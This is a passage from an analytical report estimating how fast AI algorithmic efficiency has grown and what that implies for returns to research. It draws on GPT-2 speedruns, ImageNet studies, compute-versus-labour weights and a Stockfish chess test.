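The closest public counterpart is a result by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026). OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for a week, for about $43,000. In January 2026, Karpathy slightly beat GPT-2's score on a set of 22 tests with about three hours of training on eight Nvidia H100 chips, for $73. The cost had fallen 600-fold in seven years, again about 2.5× a year.

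But the 600-fold fall is in dollar cost, and much of it comes from better chips. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026) estimates that a dollar bought about ten times as much computation in 2024 as in 2019. Dividing 600 by ten leaves a 60-fold gain, or 1.8× a year, which still includes getting more work out of each chip. If the 700-fold fall in training time also includes faster hardware, it too overstates the gain in algorithmic efficiency.

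*Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* gets its own estimate from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition that began in 2024. Entrants try to train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss as fast as possible, always on the same eight chips. Each record is fully documented, so one can estimate how many operations it took. Combining these records with the original GPT-2 gives a 30-fold gain since 2019, or 1.6× a year.

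The competition fixes the training data, so the 30-fold gain excludes gains from better data. Karpathy matched the smallest GPT-2 on one benchmark with less than a tenth of the original amount of text. Including a tenfold saving for data raises the total to about 300-fold, or 2.2× a year. Not all of that saving comes from better text, because OpenAI had trained GPT-2 inefficiently, repeating the same material many times.

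Speedruns also show that counting operations, as most of this literature does, misses little of the recent progress. Between 2024 and 2026, improvements that made the chips run faster without reducing the number of operations contributed a factor of only about 1.1. But entrants can tailor their tricks to this one small model, and the competition's founder has said that some won't work on larger ones.

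The GPT-2 figures are well below the 6× to 16× a year from recent benchmarks. A tenfold annual gain would have made training 10 million times more efficient in seven years, and no gain that large has occurred at GPT-2's level. Ho is uneasy about a similar comparison between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. They appeared almost six years apart, so 10× a year implies a nearly millionfold gain, although their designs don't look very different. Better data and methods that save more at larger scales may account for some of the difference. The rate for a small text predictor is a poor substitute for the rate at the frontier, and vice versa.

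### Two calibrations of the returns

Two published calculations turn these rates into a value for r. Ho and Whitfill used the 3× estimate and OpenAI's inputs since November 2022. With a compute weight of 0.67, effort growth is

$$g_F = 0.67 \times 1.3 + 0.33 \times 0.85 = 0.871 + 0.281 \approx 1.15$$

and the returns to research are

$$r = \frac{g_A}{g_F} = \frac{1.10}{1.15} \approx 0.95$$

On this estimate, a permanent doubling of research effort eventually raises efficiency by a factor of 1.94.

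The numerator and denominator of this fraction don't match very well. The inputs cover the years since ChatGPT, whereas the 3× comes mostly from earlier models. The inputs also include OpenAI's staff and compute for post-training, but the 3× excludes the gains from it. If post-training has added to efficiency growth, the numerator is too small, so r is too low.

Cunningham and colleagues divide the same 2024 estimate by their own figure for effort growth, ln 3, and get r = 1. Because they and Ho and Whitfill use the same efficiency estimate, the agreement between their results shows only that the two teams made similar assumptions about inputs.

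The other calculation comes from the AI forecasters' online exchange of early 2025. They assumed that efficiency grew 3.5× a year. With their figures for compute (4× a year) and labour (1.6×), the corrected calculation is

$$r = \frac{\ln 3.5}{0.4 \ln 4 + 0.6 \ln 1.6} = \frac{1.25}{0.84} \approx 1.5$$

The first version of this calculation mistakenly compared yearly multiples instead of growth rates. Over a year, effort rose by a factor of 4^0.4 × 1.6^0.6 = 2.31, while efficiency rose by a factor of 3.5. The calculation used the ratio of the two, 3.5 / 2.31 = 1.52, as a fixed constant, so doubling labour appeared to multiply progress by 1.52 × 2^0.6 = 2.3. Because this is more than 2, AI researchers seemed able to make progress accelerate without any additional compute.

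The same data give the opposite answer when measured over six months. Effort then rises by a factor of 1.52 and efficiency by 1.87, so the supposed constant is 1.23. Doubling labour multiplies progress by 1.87, which is less than 2, and progress slows. Over two years, the result would be 3.5, although only the length of the period has changed.

Taking the ratio of growth rates avoids the problem because the length of the period cancels. Over six months, the logarithm of each multiple is half its one-year value, so the ratio is still 1.5. Another participant in the exchange pointed this out, and the person who made the original calculation accepted the correction.

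Nearly half of the gap between 0.95 and 1.5, on a logarithmic scale, comes from measuring labour differently. The forecasters' 1.6× for labour already allows for the losses from parallel work, whereas Ho and Whitfill's calculation uses headcount. Measured by headcount, the forecasters' effort grows at 1.03 a year and their r falls to about 1.2. The forecasters' faster assumed efficiency growth explains somewhat more of the remaining gap than the different inputs and weights do.

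The forecasters mainly wanted to know whether AI researchers could sustain acceleration with fixed compute. Multiplying 1.5 by the labour weight of 0.6 gives a feedback strength of 0.9, just below the threshold of 1, or 0.99 if efficiency grows 4× a year. These figures assume that better efficiency makes AI researchers faster. If it only provides more of them, the losses from parallel work apply and the feedback strength falls to about 0.6. But the original author came to think that doubling training efficiency is worth about a fourfold increase in labour, because it also makes the researchers more capable. That would double the feedback strength from 0.9 to 1.8. Much of the disagreement about acceleration is therefore about how to convert efficiency into labour, which can't be resolved by measuring g.

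With Ho and Whitfill's inputs, raising efficiency growth from 3× to 10× a year increases r from 0.95 to 2.0. This 2.1-fold increase is smaller than the several-fold one Epoch AI suggests, because r depends on the logarithm of the yearly multiple.

### Whether the rate has been constant

Both calibrations divide one average growth rate by another, which is valid only if efficiency has been growing at a constant rate. The 2024 estimate assumes a constant rate, so it can't be used to test this. Whitfill and colleagues also treat growth in time horizons as constant between 2019 and 2025. But the evidence since 2024 points to faster progress.

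Ho and colleagues found that progress on their combined benchmark scale sped up around April 2024. The best models improved by 0.35 points a year before then and by 0.69 points a year afterwards, which is 1.95 times as fast. The speedup came several months before OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, but every model that set a new record after October 2024 was a reasoning model.

This evidence is only suggestive. When Ho and colleagues ran their method on artificial data with no acceleration, it still detected one 38% of the time on average. They had also decided to count an acceleration as detected only if the rate at least doubled, and it rose by a factor of 1.95. However, METR's time horizons began growing faster at about the same time. *METR Time Horizons* (2026) reports growth of about 3× a year before 2024 and about 10× a year afterwards. Chan and colleagues put the doubling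 time since 2024 at about three months, down from seven. The two measures use some of the same models, so they aren't independent, but it would be a strange coincidence if both showed a false acceleration in the same year.

When the pace of capability growth doubles, the implied growth in efficiency rises by a much larger factor, because compute growth already accounted for part of the earlier pace. With k = 0.168, improvement of 0.35 points a year requires effective compute to grow at 2.1, and 0.69 points requires 4.1. If training compute grew 5× a year throughout, a rate of 1.61, efficiency growth rose from 0.49 to 2.49, or from 1.6× to 12× a year. The average over the whole period is close to the 6× that Ho and colleagues report, but on this reading efficiency did not grow at 6× in any period.

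The method of Whitfill and colleagues gives a more extreme result for recent time horizons. If horizons grow 10× a year while γ and the growth of training compute stay the same, efficiency grows about 40× a year. Laboratories are unlikely to have begun finding better methods that quickly. The estimate of γ probably no longer applies, because it came from models without reasoning training, and compute spent on reasoning may lengthen time horizons much more than the same amount spent in other ways.

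*METR Time Horizons* predicts that the faster growth will end in 2026 or 2027 for a related reason. Laboratories initially used very little compute for reinforcement learning, so they could multiply that amount many times without greatly increasing their total compute. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the total, it can't grow much faster than the total. On this account, the acceleration came largely from moving compute to a neglected use. Discovering that use was algorithmic progress, but scaling it up doesn't require discoveries to come faster.

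The Jones law limits what a single breakthrough can explain. A discovery that suddenly made all research more productive would speed up progress at once, but the effect would then fade. With λ = 1 and the seven-month half-life implied by OpenAI's inputs, only about a tenth would remain after two years. The METR data that showed 10× growth run to January 2026, nearly two years after the break. Faster growth in research compute doesn't seem to be the cause either, since OpenAI's has followed roughly the same exponential trend since 2018. The remaining explanations are a series of breakthroughs, a lower λ that makes the effect fade more slowly, or inputs missing from the data, such as spending on post-training data.

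These explanations have different implications for r. If efficiency growth is rising because it is still catching up with the growth of effort, dividing the two rates gives too low a value. The correct formula adds a term for the acceleration:

$$r = \frac{1}{g_F}\left(g_A + \frac{1}{\beta}\frac{d\ln g_A}{dt}\right)$$

With β = 1, growth that is currently 3× a year and whose continuous rate is rising by 20% a year would imply r = 1.13 instead of 0.95. But if a new kind of training has temporarily made research more productive, or if unrecorded compute explains the recent rate, that rate is higher than the measured effort can sustain, and using 10× a year would overestimate r.

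## Computer vision: the measured rates and the returns they imply

The best-known early measurements of algorithmic efficiency come from image recognition. One study found that efficiency doubled every 16 months, and another found that it doubled every 9 months. If the number of researchers is the only input, these rates imply returns to research, r, of about 0.8 and 1.45. Counting compute as well lowers both figures, because compute has probably grown faster than the number of researchers.

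### Matching AlexNet with less compute

Both studies use ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. For *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown took network designs from 2012 to 2019 and used open-source code to train most of them from scratch until they matched AlexNet's accuracy, with the right label among the network's top five guesses for 79.1% of the test images. They calculated each network's training compute by multiplying the operations per image by the number of images and the number of passes through the training set.

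The most efficient design, EfficientNet-b0, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet to reach the target. It took 22 times fewer passes, and each pass took half as many operations. GoogLeNet, from 2014, used 2.6 times as many operations per pass as AlexNet but took 11 times fewer passes, so it was still about four times as efficient overall.

A doubling every 16 months is a growth rate of 0.52, or 1.7× a year. This figure depends somewhat on training details. AlexNet got within half a percent of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and if its creators had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold and the growth rate 0.49. Hernandez and Brown also made the newer networks' learning steps shrink more smoothly during training but left AlexNet's schedule unchanged, which often raised a newer network's measured efficiency two- to fourfold. They found a similar rate of progress when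 they used ResNet-50's higher accuracy as the target.

### Fitting a curve to 124 models

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, retrained nothing. They collected the published accuracy, training data and estimated compute of 124 ImageNet models and fitted a statistical model to all of them. In this model, accuracy is the product of two S-shaped curves, one for effective compute and one for effective data, so a shortage of either holds accuracy down. On a logarithmic scale, effective compute is

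$$C = \text{constant} + 0.159\,(\text{year} - 2012) + 0.154\,\ln(\text{compute})$$

A year of better methods therefore has the same effect as 0.159/0.154 = 1.03 log units of extra compute, or doubling compute about every eight months. Erdil and Besiroglu repeated the fit on random resamples of the data and report the average doubling time, 8.95 months. Rounded to nine months, this gives a growth rate of 0.92, or 2.5× a year. The 95% interval for the doubling time runs from 3.55 to 25.4 months, or from 10× to 1.4× a year. They found no clear sign that better methods also reduced the number of images a model needs.

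Erdil and Besiroglu then divided the improvement between pairs of well-known models into contributions from methods, compute and data. The size of each contribution depends on the order in which the three are changed, so they averaged over every possible order. Better methods account for 65% of the improvement from AlexNet to ResNet-50, but only 34% of the improvement from ResNet-50 to ViT-e, a much larger and later network. The share falls mainly because the later models used far more compute and data. Because the fitted model holds the growth rate of efficiency constant, the fall is not evidence that discoveries got harder. Erdil and Besiroglu warn that their data are too poor to show whether the rate was constant.

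### Why the two rates differ

A doubling every nine months compounds to a gain of about 650-fold over seven years, compared with the 44-fold gain in the AlexNet experiments. Erdil and Besiroglu offer two main explanations for the gap, but neither accounts for much of it.

The first is that AlexNet's accuracy is an easy target. Older methods can reach an easy target with a modest amount of extra compute, so newer methods save little, but older methods may need enormously more compute to reach a hard one. In the paper's table, the compute needed for 88% accuracy halves every 0.67 months, which would be a gain of roughly 250,000-fold a year. But for 60% accuracy, slightly below AlexNet's 63%, the halving time is 7.7 months. If an easy target were the main reason for the slower estimate, the figure at 60% should be close to 16 months.

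The second explanation is that retraining old networks with modern software libraries hides some of the progress, because the old networks benefit from the libraries too. But the AlexNet experiments counted operations, and better libraries mostly speed up operations without reducing their number. Libraries could still affect the nine-month estimate where the compute figures come from training time and an assumed rate of chip use. If chips did more work per hour than assumed, the figures would understate the model's compute, and the difference would look like algorithmic progress.

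Scale may matter more. The AlexNet experiments stopped training each network once it reached AlexNet's 2012 accuracy, so they tested new designs only on small training runs. Erdil and Besiroglu used each model at the size its developers chose, so their data could reflect the gains from designs that work best with a lot of compute. They make this argument elsewhere in the paper, noting that a miniature vision Transformer does badly with the compute of a 1989 network.

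The gap could also be noise, since 16 months is well inside the interval around the nine-month estimate. No later study seems to have settled the question. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, a running list of its research on the subject, includes no new estimate for vision in its entries from August 2025 to September 2026.

### Counting authors and papers

Calculating returns from these rates also requires the growth rate of research effort. To measure it, Erdil and colleagues counted the distinct authors who had published papers listed under both "computer vision" and "deep learning" in OpenAlex, a public database of academic work. They divided efficiency growth by author growth and got r = 1.45. Since efficiency grew at 0.92 a year, this implies that the number of authors grew at about 0.64 a year, or 1.9× annually.

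At that pace, the number of authors rises almost 600-fold between 2012 and 2022. The field certainly expanded, but much of this increase is probably because the category was nearly empty at the start. Many of the new authors would have been vision researchers who switched to neural networks. A broader count would grow more slowly and give a higher r. For example, if the true research workforce grew by 30% a year, r would be 3.5.

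Like the laboratory figures, the count leaves out ideas borrowed from other fields, such as the Transformer, which came from work on language. It also gives a student with one paper the same weight as a professor with twenty.

Ho and Whitfill addressed this last problem by counting papers instead of authors, so that productive researchers count for more. They used the same two OpenAlex categories for vision and the same statistical method. Their central estimate of r was again above 1, but the range extended below 1. A drawback of counting papers is that a minor variation on an existing network counts as much as a new design.

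### A Bayesian estimate from one growth rate

The Jones law has three unknowns, λ, β and θ, but the vision data give only an average growth rate, which many combinations of the three fit exactly. Erdil and colleagues therefore used Bayesian inference, which starts with a probability distribution over the unknowns, called the prior, and updates it using the data.

The procedure can be pictured as many trials, each of which draws values for λ, β, θ and the size of random shocks from the prior. Each draw is then weighted by how likely its values were to produce the observed gain in efficiency, given the record of author numbers. That gain is about 10,000-fold over ten years if efficiency doubles every nine months. The distribution of the weighted draws is the posterior.

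The prior for both λ and β has a median of 1 and a very long upper tail, with 90% of the probability between 0.08 and 12.7. The table compares the priors with the results for vision.

| Quantity | Prior median | Prior 90% interval | Posterior median | Posterior 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ | 1 | 0.08–12.7 | 1.41 | 0.29–6.0 |
| β | 1 | 0.08–12.7 | 0.99 | 0.22–4.1 |
| r | 1 | 0.03–37.5 | 1.44 | 0.82–2.4 |

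A single observation narrows the interval for r from three orders of magnitude to a factor of three, while λ and β stay highly uncertain, as expected under steady growth. But it isn't obvious that the field was growing steadily, and on this point the analysis relies heavily on the prior.

The reason is the prior on θ, which sets how fast efficiency grows at the start. Erdil and colleagues scaled it so that initial growth is typically close to the steady rate. To see what this assumption contributes, let m be the ratio of initial growth to the steady rate, and let the number of authors grow at a constant rate $g_L$ for T years. Leaving out random shocks, the solution of the Jones law gives

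$$r = \frac{\lambda \ln (A_T/A_0)}{\ln\left[1 + m\,(e^{\lambda g_L T} - 1)\right]}$$

If m = 1, the right side reduces to the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of authors, whatever the value of λ. Other values of m give different answers from the same data:

| Initial growth relative to the steady rate, m | r if λ = 1 | r if λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 6.1 |
| 0.41 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
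| 1 | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| 2.4 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 0.7 |

The prior puts roughly half its probability on values of m between 0.41 and 2.4. With λ = 1, this range corresponds to r between 1.3 and 1.7, close to the middle half of the published posterior (1.24 to 1.60). So, as with reinforcement learning, the posterior median of 1.44 is not independent support for the 1.45 from simple division.

The starting point matters less for vision than it would for a field whose author numbers grew more slowly. With author numbers growing at 0.64 a year and λ = 1, its influence halves every 13 months, so most of the decade would have been close to steady growth whatever happened in 2012. The right-hand column of the table shows how much more the starting point matters if λ is small. A single growth rate isn't enough to determine which column is closer to the truth, or to test whether the Jones law describes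 the field at all. Epoch AI gives more weight to its lower estimate for the chess program Stockfish, for which it had more than 250 observations.

The interval for r also leaves out the uncertainty in the nine-month doubling time. With the same author growth, the doubling times at the ends of their interval would give r values of 0.5 and 3.7. The 16-month figure would give 0.82, although it covers a shorter period, in which the number of authors may have grown at a different rate. Whether r is above 1 in vision therefore depends on which efficiency measurement one accepts, even before accounting for compute.

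### A study that includes compute

Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, tried to measure how much compute and researchers each contribute to progress in vision. They gathered 151 models for classifying ImageNet photographs or locating objects in MS COCO images, from papers published between 2012 and 2021.

They measured each paper's contribution by how far its model improved on the models that other papers of the time used as a baseline. To compare improvements at different levels of accuracy, they used the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. Going from 80% to 84% accuracy, for example, raises the odds from 4 to 5.25 and their natural log by 0.27. They measured compute by estimating the number of operations used to train each model.

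Measuring the researchers was harder. Besiroglu and colleagues trained a neural network on about 49,000 machine-learning papers to predict each paper's citations and the standing of its journal or conference from its authors' track records. The network compressed what it had learned about a team into a single number before making its predictions, and they used that number as their measure of the team's human capital. It explained more than half of the variation in these outcomes, four to five times as much as common measures such as earlier citations.

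They then compared papers from the same year, whose teams could all draw on roughly the same published ideas. The compute elasticity is the percentage by which the improvement rises when a team uses 1% more compute, and the human-capital elasticity is the equivalent for 1% more researchers.

| Task | Compute elasticity | Human-capital elasticity | Implied share of compute in spending |
|---|---|---|---|
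| Image classification | 0.11–0.14 | 0.25–0.35 | 29–31% |
| Object detection | 0.25 | 0.32–0.35 | 41–44% |
| Both tasks together | 0.15–0.18 | 0.28–0.30 | 34–37% |

The last column is the compute elasticity divided by the sum of the two elasticities, which is the compute weight, ε, when the weights add up to one. Spending a third of a budget on compute is unusual in science. In American academic research, equipment and software take about 6% of spending across science and engineering, and between 3% and 20% in most individual fields. But a third is only about half of the 67% derived from OpenAI's budget. Besiroglu and colleagues also estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers and found values close to 1, which supports using fixed weights.

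Compute's weight of about a third has two serious weaknesses. First, part of the compute elasticity may reflect scaling instead of research, because a model trained with more compute is usually more accurate even if its designers had no new ideas. The data also record only the compute used to train the published model, not the compute used in the experiments that led to it. Second, the human-capital score has no natural unit. If doubling the score really meant quadrupling research ability, the human-capital elasticity would be half as large, and compute's share would rise from 34% to 51%.

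### From compute elasticity to steady growth

Besiroglu and colleagues wanted to know what would happen to economic growth if all research became as dependent on compute as vision research. Write a for the compute elasticity, b for the human-capital elasticity and n for the growth of the labour force. On the steady path, growing inputs have to offset growing difficulty:

$$\beta g_A = a\,g_K + b\,n$$

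In their model, people save a fixed share of their income and invest it, so capital ends up growing as fast as total output, which is $g_A + n$. Substituting this for $g_K$ gives

$$g_A = \frac{a+b}{\beta - a}\,n$$

The compute elasticity appears twice because compute contributes directly to research and the resulting growth funds more compute. As a approaches β, the steady rate rises without limit.

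They set β = 0.5 and b = 0.4, based on earlier research. If capital takes 6% of research spending, a is about 0.03 and the steady rate is 0.9 times the growth of the labour force. If capital takes 34%, the share they found for computer vision, a is 0.21 and the steady rate is 0.61/0.29 = 2.1 times labour-force growth. With the labour force growing at 1% a year, their two pooled estimates imply productivity growth of 2.1% to 2.4% a year, compared with a US average of 1.2% since 1948.

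This prediction uses b = 0.4, which is higher than the elasticity measured in vision. With both measured elasticities, the formula gives growth of only 1.2% to 1.5%. That is still above the 0.9% it gives for ordinary research, so compute-heavy research does raise the steady rate, but most of the predicted acceleration comes from assuming that researchers remain as productive as before while compute becomes more productive.

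### What compute does to the returns

For AI software, one can use the observed growth of compute instead of deriving it from the wider economy. Besiroglu and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of milestone AI models doubled about every six months in the deep-learning era, a growth rate of 1.39. Combining this with a growth rate of 0.64 in the number of authors gives the following returns.

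| Compute weight | Effort growth | r if efficiency doubles every 9 months | r if it doubles every 16 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (people only) | 0.64 | 1.45 | 0.82 |
| 0.34 (vision study) | 0.89 | 1.04 | 0.58 |
| 0.67 (OpenAI's budget) | 1.14 | 0.81 | 0.46 |

Efficiency growth is the same in every row. Compute doubles about twice as often as the number of authors, so giving compute more weight makes effort grow faster, and the same progress implies lower returns. If compute had grown more slowly than the number of authors, including it would have raised r instead.

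These figures probably overstate the effect of compute. Milestone models are among the largest of their time, but many vision researchers work at universities, where compute has probably grown more slowly. If the compute available for vision experiments grew only as fast as the number of authors, r would stay at 1.45 whatever weight compute is given.

Ho and Whitfill use the number of papers as a proxy for total research effort, which in their model combines labour and compute. If the number of papers reflects both, adding compute separately would count it twice. But a paper counts the same whether it reports a training run of 10¹⁸ operations or 10²², so the number of papers can't fully reflect the growth of compute.

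The distinction also affects the feedback strength with a fixed stock of chips, which is r times the labour weight. With r = 1.45 and a labour weight of 0.33, the feedback strength is 0.48. If the count measures only people, r drops to 0.81 and the feedback strength to 0.27.

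## Which parameter combinations fit the record

For language models, the published growth rates of efficiency and research effort are consistent with any value of r, the returns to research, from about 0.6 to 2.7. The record rules out some combinations of assumptions, but researchers and compute have grown so quickly together that very different accounts of AI research fit it equally well.

### The returns implied by each pair of rates

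The table combines four rates of efficiency growth in language models with three rates of effort growth, which are based on OpenAI's inputs since late 2022. Effort grows at 0.85 a year if it depends only on staff, 1.15 if compute has a fixed weight of 0.67, and 1.30 if it depends only on compute.

| Efficiency growth | r if effort grows at 0.85 | r if effort grows at 1.15 | r if effort grows at 1.30 |
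|---|---|---|---|
| 2.23× a year | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| 3× a year | 1.29 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| 6× a year | 2.11 | 1.56 | 1.38 |
| 10× a year | 2.71 | 2.00 | 1.77 |

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives the lowest efficiency rate, which it found by adding up the savings from individual innovations between 2012 and 2023. The other rates come from the 2024 estimate based on loss, the estimate from combined benchmarks, and the overall judgement of Epoch AI's Anson Ho.

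The value of r depends more on efficiency growth than on effort growth. It nearly triples from the top of a column to the bottom, but changes by a factor of only about 1.5 from one end of a row to the other. In the middle column, a permanent doubling of effort eventually multiplies efficiency by 1.62 at the top and by 4 at the bottom. Tadepalli's 95% interval for efficiency returns, 0.45 to 2.52, includes every value in the table except the largest. In his simulations, progress accelerates without extra compute or staff in 85% of the draws in the fastest fifth for efficiency growth and in none of those in the slowest fifth.

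The two lowest rates mostly cover years before ChatGPT, while all three columns cover the years after it. If effort grew more slowly in the earlier period, the first two rows understate r. The 6× and 10× rows match the period of the input data better, which favours values of r above 1, but the 10× rate is a judgement and the 6× rate depends on three generations of Llama.

### Can one value fit both language and vision?

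With a compute weight of 0.67, effort in computer vision grew at about 1.14 a year, almost exactly as fast as OpenAI's. If both had the same r, their efficiency should have grown at about the same rate.

A doubling every nine months in vision is 2.5× a year and gives r = 0.81. The same r implies 2.5× a year for language models, which falls between the first two rows of the table. The slower vision estimate, a doubling every 16 months, gives r = 0.46 and implies 1.7× a year for language models. That is below every row of the table but within the 1.6× to 2.2× a year implied by the GPT-2 speedruns. The 16-month estimate and the speedruns both hold performance at an old, fairly easy level, so the difference between slow and fast estimates may come more from the choice of performance target than from the field.

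A shared r of 2 is much harder to defend. It would require efficiency in vision to have doubled every 3.6 months, which is barely above 3.55 months, the lower end of the 95% interval around the nine-month estimate.

Even so, a match at 0.8 would be weak evidence for the model. The Jones law doesn't require two fields to have the same returns, and estimates for other technologies range from about 0.3 for American productivity to 5 for computer chips. The match also doesn't help determine the compute weight, because the two fields agree about as well if only people count, with r at 1.45 in vision and 1.29 in language models at 3× a year.

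### Combinations that the record rules out

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* includes a model that counts near-frontier experiments, in which researchers and experiments are nearly perfect complements and the number of experiments is constant. Together, these assumptions imply that research effort stopped growing years ago, however many people the laboratories hired.

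Under the Jones law, constant effort makes the growth rate fall as

$$g(t) = \frac{g_0}{1 + \beta g_0 t}$$

where g₀ is the growth rate at the start. Suppose efficiency initially triples each year. With β = 1, it rises only 12-fold in ten years, compared with 59,000-fold at a constant 3× a year, and by the end it is growing by about 10% a year. With β = 0.1, the rate still falls to 1.7× a year. To keep the growth rate within a tenth of its starting value for a decade, β would have to be about 0.01. Measured efficiency shows no such slowdown and may have sped up since 2024. Strict complements, a constant number of frontier experiments and a β clearly above zero therefore can't all be right.

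The assumption most likely to be at fault is that the number of experiments stays constant. The paper's model includes a multiplier for how well small experiments predict large ones. If results from runs a thousandth of the frontier size carry over, the multiplier is 1,000. A constant multiplier makes no difference, but a rising one allows more experiments. For the number of experiments to grow as fast as OpenAI's staff, the multiplier would have to rise 2.3× a year, or almost 5,000-fold in a decade. This is less extreme than it sounds, because if the largest training runs grow 5× a year, the experiments could still grow about 2.1× a year in absolute size. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped to train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". That suggests extrapolation is difficult, but researchers may still have become better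 at it.

Another way to fit the record is to drop strict complementarity. With fixed weights and a constant number of frontier experiments, growth in staff still raises effort, but only at 0.28 a year. Efficiency growth of 3× a year then needs r = 1.10/0.28, or about 3.9. That would be high for software, although chips have higher returns. Growth of 10× a year would need r = 8.2, which is higher than for any technology discussed so far.

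In this version, the strength of AI researchers' feedback on progress is r times the labour weight, or 3.9 × 0.33 = 1.3, which is above the threshold of 1 for self-sustaining acceleration. If people have tripled efficiency every year without an increase in useful experiments, a rapidly growing AI workforce could do even better. A shortage of frontier experiments prevents runaway progress only if it also slowed progress in the past.

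The record also rules out most forms of Romer's case, in which β = 0. With λ = 1 and OpenAI's effort growth, the growth rate would multiply by 3.2 every year. Efficiency growth of 3× a year would become 32× the next year and about 57,000× the year after. A small λ is harder to exclude. With λ = 0.1, the growth rate rises by 12% a year, an acceleration that could go undetected in the noisy data on language models. With λ = 0, efficiency grows at a constant rate regardless of research effort, which fits a steady trend perfectly.

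### What steady growth cannot identify

A perfect fit with λ = 0 is possible because steady growth requires only that λ times the growth rate of effort equal β times that of efficiency. If effort grows at a rate of 1.15 a year and efficiency triples each year, the pairs λ = 0.3, β = 0.31 and λ = 1, β = 1.05 fit equally well. But a sudden doubling of effort would raise the pace of progress by 23% under the first pair and 100% under the second.

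More data of the same kind improves estimates of λ and β only very slowly. As a rule of thumb, Erdil and colleagues multiply the actual number of observations by 1 − ρ² to get the effective number for separating λ from β, where ρ is the correlation between the logarithms of efficiency and effort. At a correlation of 0.99, fifty observations are equivalent to about one.

Other models besides the Jones law also fit steady growth. The Jones law puts no limit on how much research people can do in parallel, so under it a large enough increase in effort could produce any amount of progress in five minutes. Ho and Whitfill describe an alternative by the economist Phil Trammell in which the current quality of the software limits how much extra effort can achieve at once. Both models allow smooth growth when effort rises smoothly. Their predictions differ for a sudden arrival of millions of AI researchers,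 which no past episode resembles.

The contributions of compute and labour are just as hard to separate. Every row in the next table is consistent with OpenAI's inputs and with efficiency growing 3× a year. The last two columns show how fast efficiency would grow in the long run if one input stopped growing and the other kept growing at its old pace.

| How compute and labour combine | r that fits | Compute stops growing | Staff stop growing |
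|---|---|---|---|
| Only people count | 1.29 | 3.0× a year | fades to zero |
| Fixed weights, 0.2 on compute | 1.17 | 2.2× | 1.4× |
| Fixed weights, 0.67 on compute | 0.95 | 1.3× | 2.3× |
| Only compute counts | 0.85 | fades to zero | 3.0× |
| Complements | 1.29 | fades to zero | fades to zero |
| Substitutes | 0.85 | 2.1× | 3.0× |

(For complements and substitutes, r comes from the long-run growth of effort.)

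The rows fit the record equally well, but their forecasts differ if something stops or slows only one input, as a chip shortage or a hiring freeze would. In the time-horizon model of Whitfill and colleagues, for example, halving the growth of compute would slow the horizon's growth by half. If people were the only research input, the horizon's growth would slow by only about a quarter, because the change would affect only the training runs.

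### A fit with a much smaller compute weight

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, separately tried to explain AI progress with both inputs, and their work shows how easily different weights can fit. They used a Cobb–Douglas function with a weight of 0.2 on compute and 0.8 on labour, because payroll makes up about 80% of the value added by American firms that do scientific research. They measured compute as the US stock of computer hardware, in operations per second, and labour as the number of Americans working as computer systems analysts or computer scientists.

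The function was compared with six measures of output, some going back five decades. Only the overall level was fitted to each measure, so the slope came entirely from the inputs and the weights. The function explains 93% of the variation in AI patents and 88% in AI papers. For chess ratings, two long-running benchmarks, and an index built from 8,858 combinations of tasks and datasets, it explains between 66% and 79%.

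These are respectable results for a formula with one free parameter, but the outputs are not algorithmic efficiency. The formula also has no term for discoveries getting harder. Each year's output depends only on that year's inputs, which is reasonable for the number of papers but, for benchmarks, implies that a field with constant staff and hardware would never improve.

The benchmarks also improved faster than the formula predicts. Papers and patents doubled about every ten years, while the benchmark measures doubled every 2.5 to 3 years. Douglas and Verstyuk suggest that AI's share of all computing has grown, so the hardware series understates the compute that AI researchers used. They note that the revenue of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, rose from 3% of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022. Their explanation is plausible, but a larger compute weight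 could also explain the faster improvement. If hardware doubles every two years and the weight is 0.67, compute growth alone would double output every three years.

The weight of 0.2 therefore comes from the payrolls of research firms in general, and the fit adds little support for using it in AI. The weight is probably too low for OpenAI, where compute takes up most of the research budget. Using 0.2 would raise r from 0.95 to 1.17 at 3× a year, which is a smaller change than moving from one row of the first table to the next.

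### A test on a chess program

To separate λ from β, researchers need a field where effort has fluctuated and efficiency has been measured often. The chess program Stockfish comes closest. Erdil and colleagues measured effort by the number of tests completed per day on Fishtest, the shared computing platform where Stockfish's developers test changes. They converted the program's Elo rating, the standard measure of chess strength, into computational savings, with a gain of about 100 points equivalent to a doubling of efficiency. This gave them 255 observations between 2013 and 2024.

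| Parameter | Best fit | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| λ | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| β | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| r | 0.83 | 0.15 |

Here the data can distinguish the two exponents because the number of tests did not follow the same smooth path as efficiency. Both exponents are well above zero, so more testing speeds up progress and past progress makes further gains harder. The estimate of r, plus or minus two standard errors, ranges from about 0.5 to 1.1. Assuming effort grew at a rate of 1.15, language models would have similar returns if their efficiency grew 2× to 3× a year, but not if it grew 6× or 10×.

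The Stockfish result is relevant to the debate about compute because it measures effort by the number of experiments rather than the number of people. But tests of a chess program don't have to grow with the size of frontier models, so the result can't show how much AI researchers need large experiments.

Erdil and colleagues tested whether effort mattered by comparing their model with one in which λ = 0. The version with effort fitted significantly better (p = 0.004). They then fitted both versions to the first 80% of the observations and predicted the rest. The version with effort assigned the later observations about 16 times the probability that the other version did. This is a modest advantage for 255 observations, and Erdil and colleagues think a different specification could overturn it. They chose the split so that the first part included the 2020 jump from the neural network.

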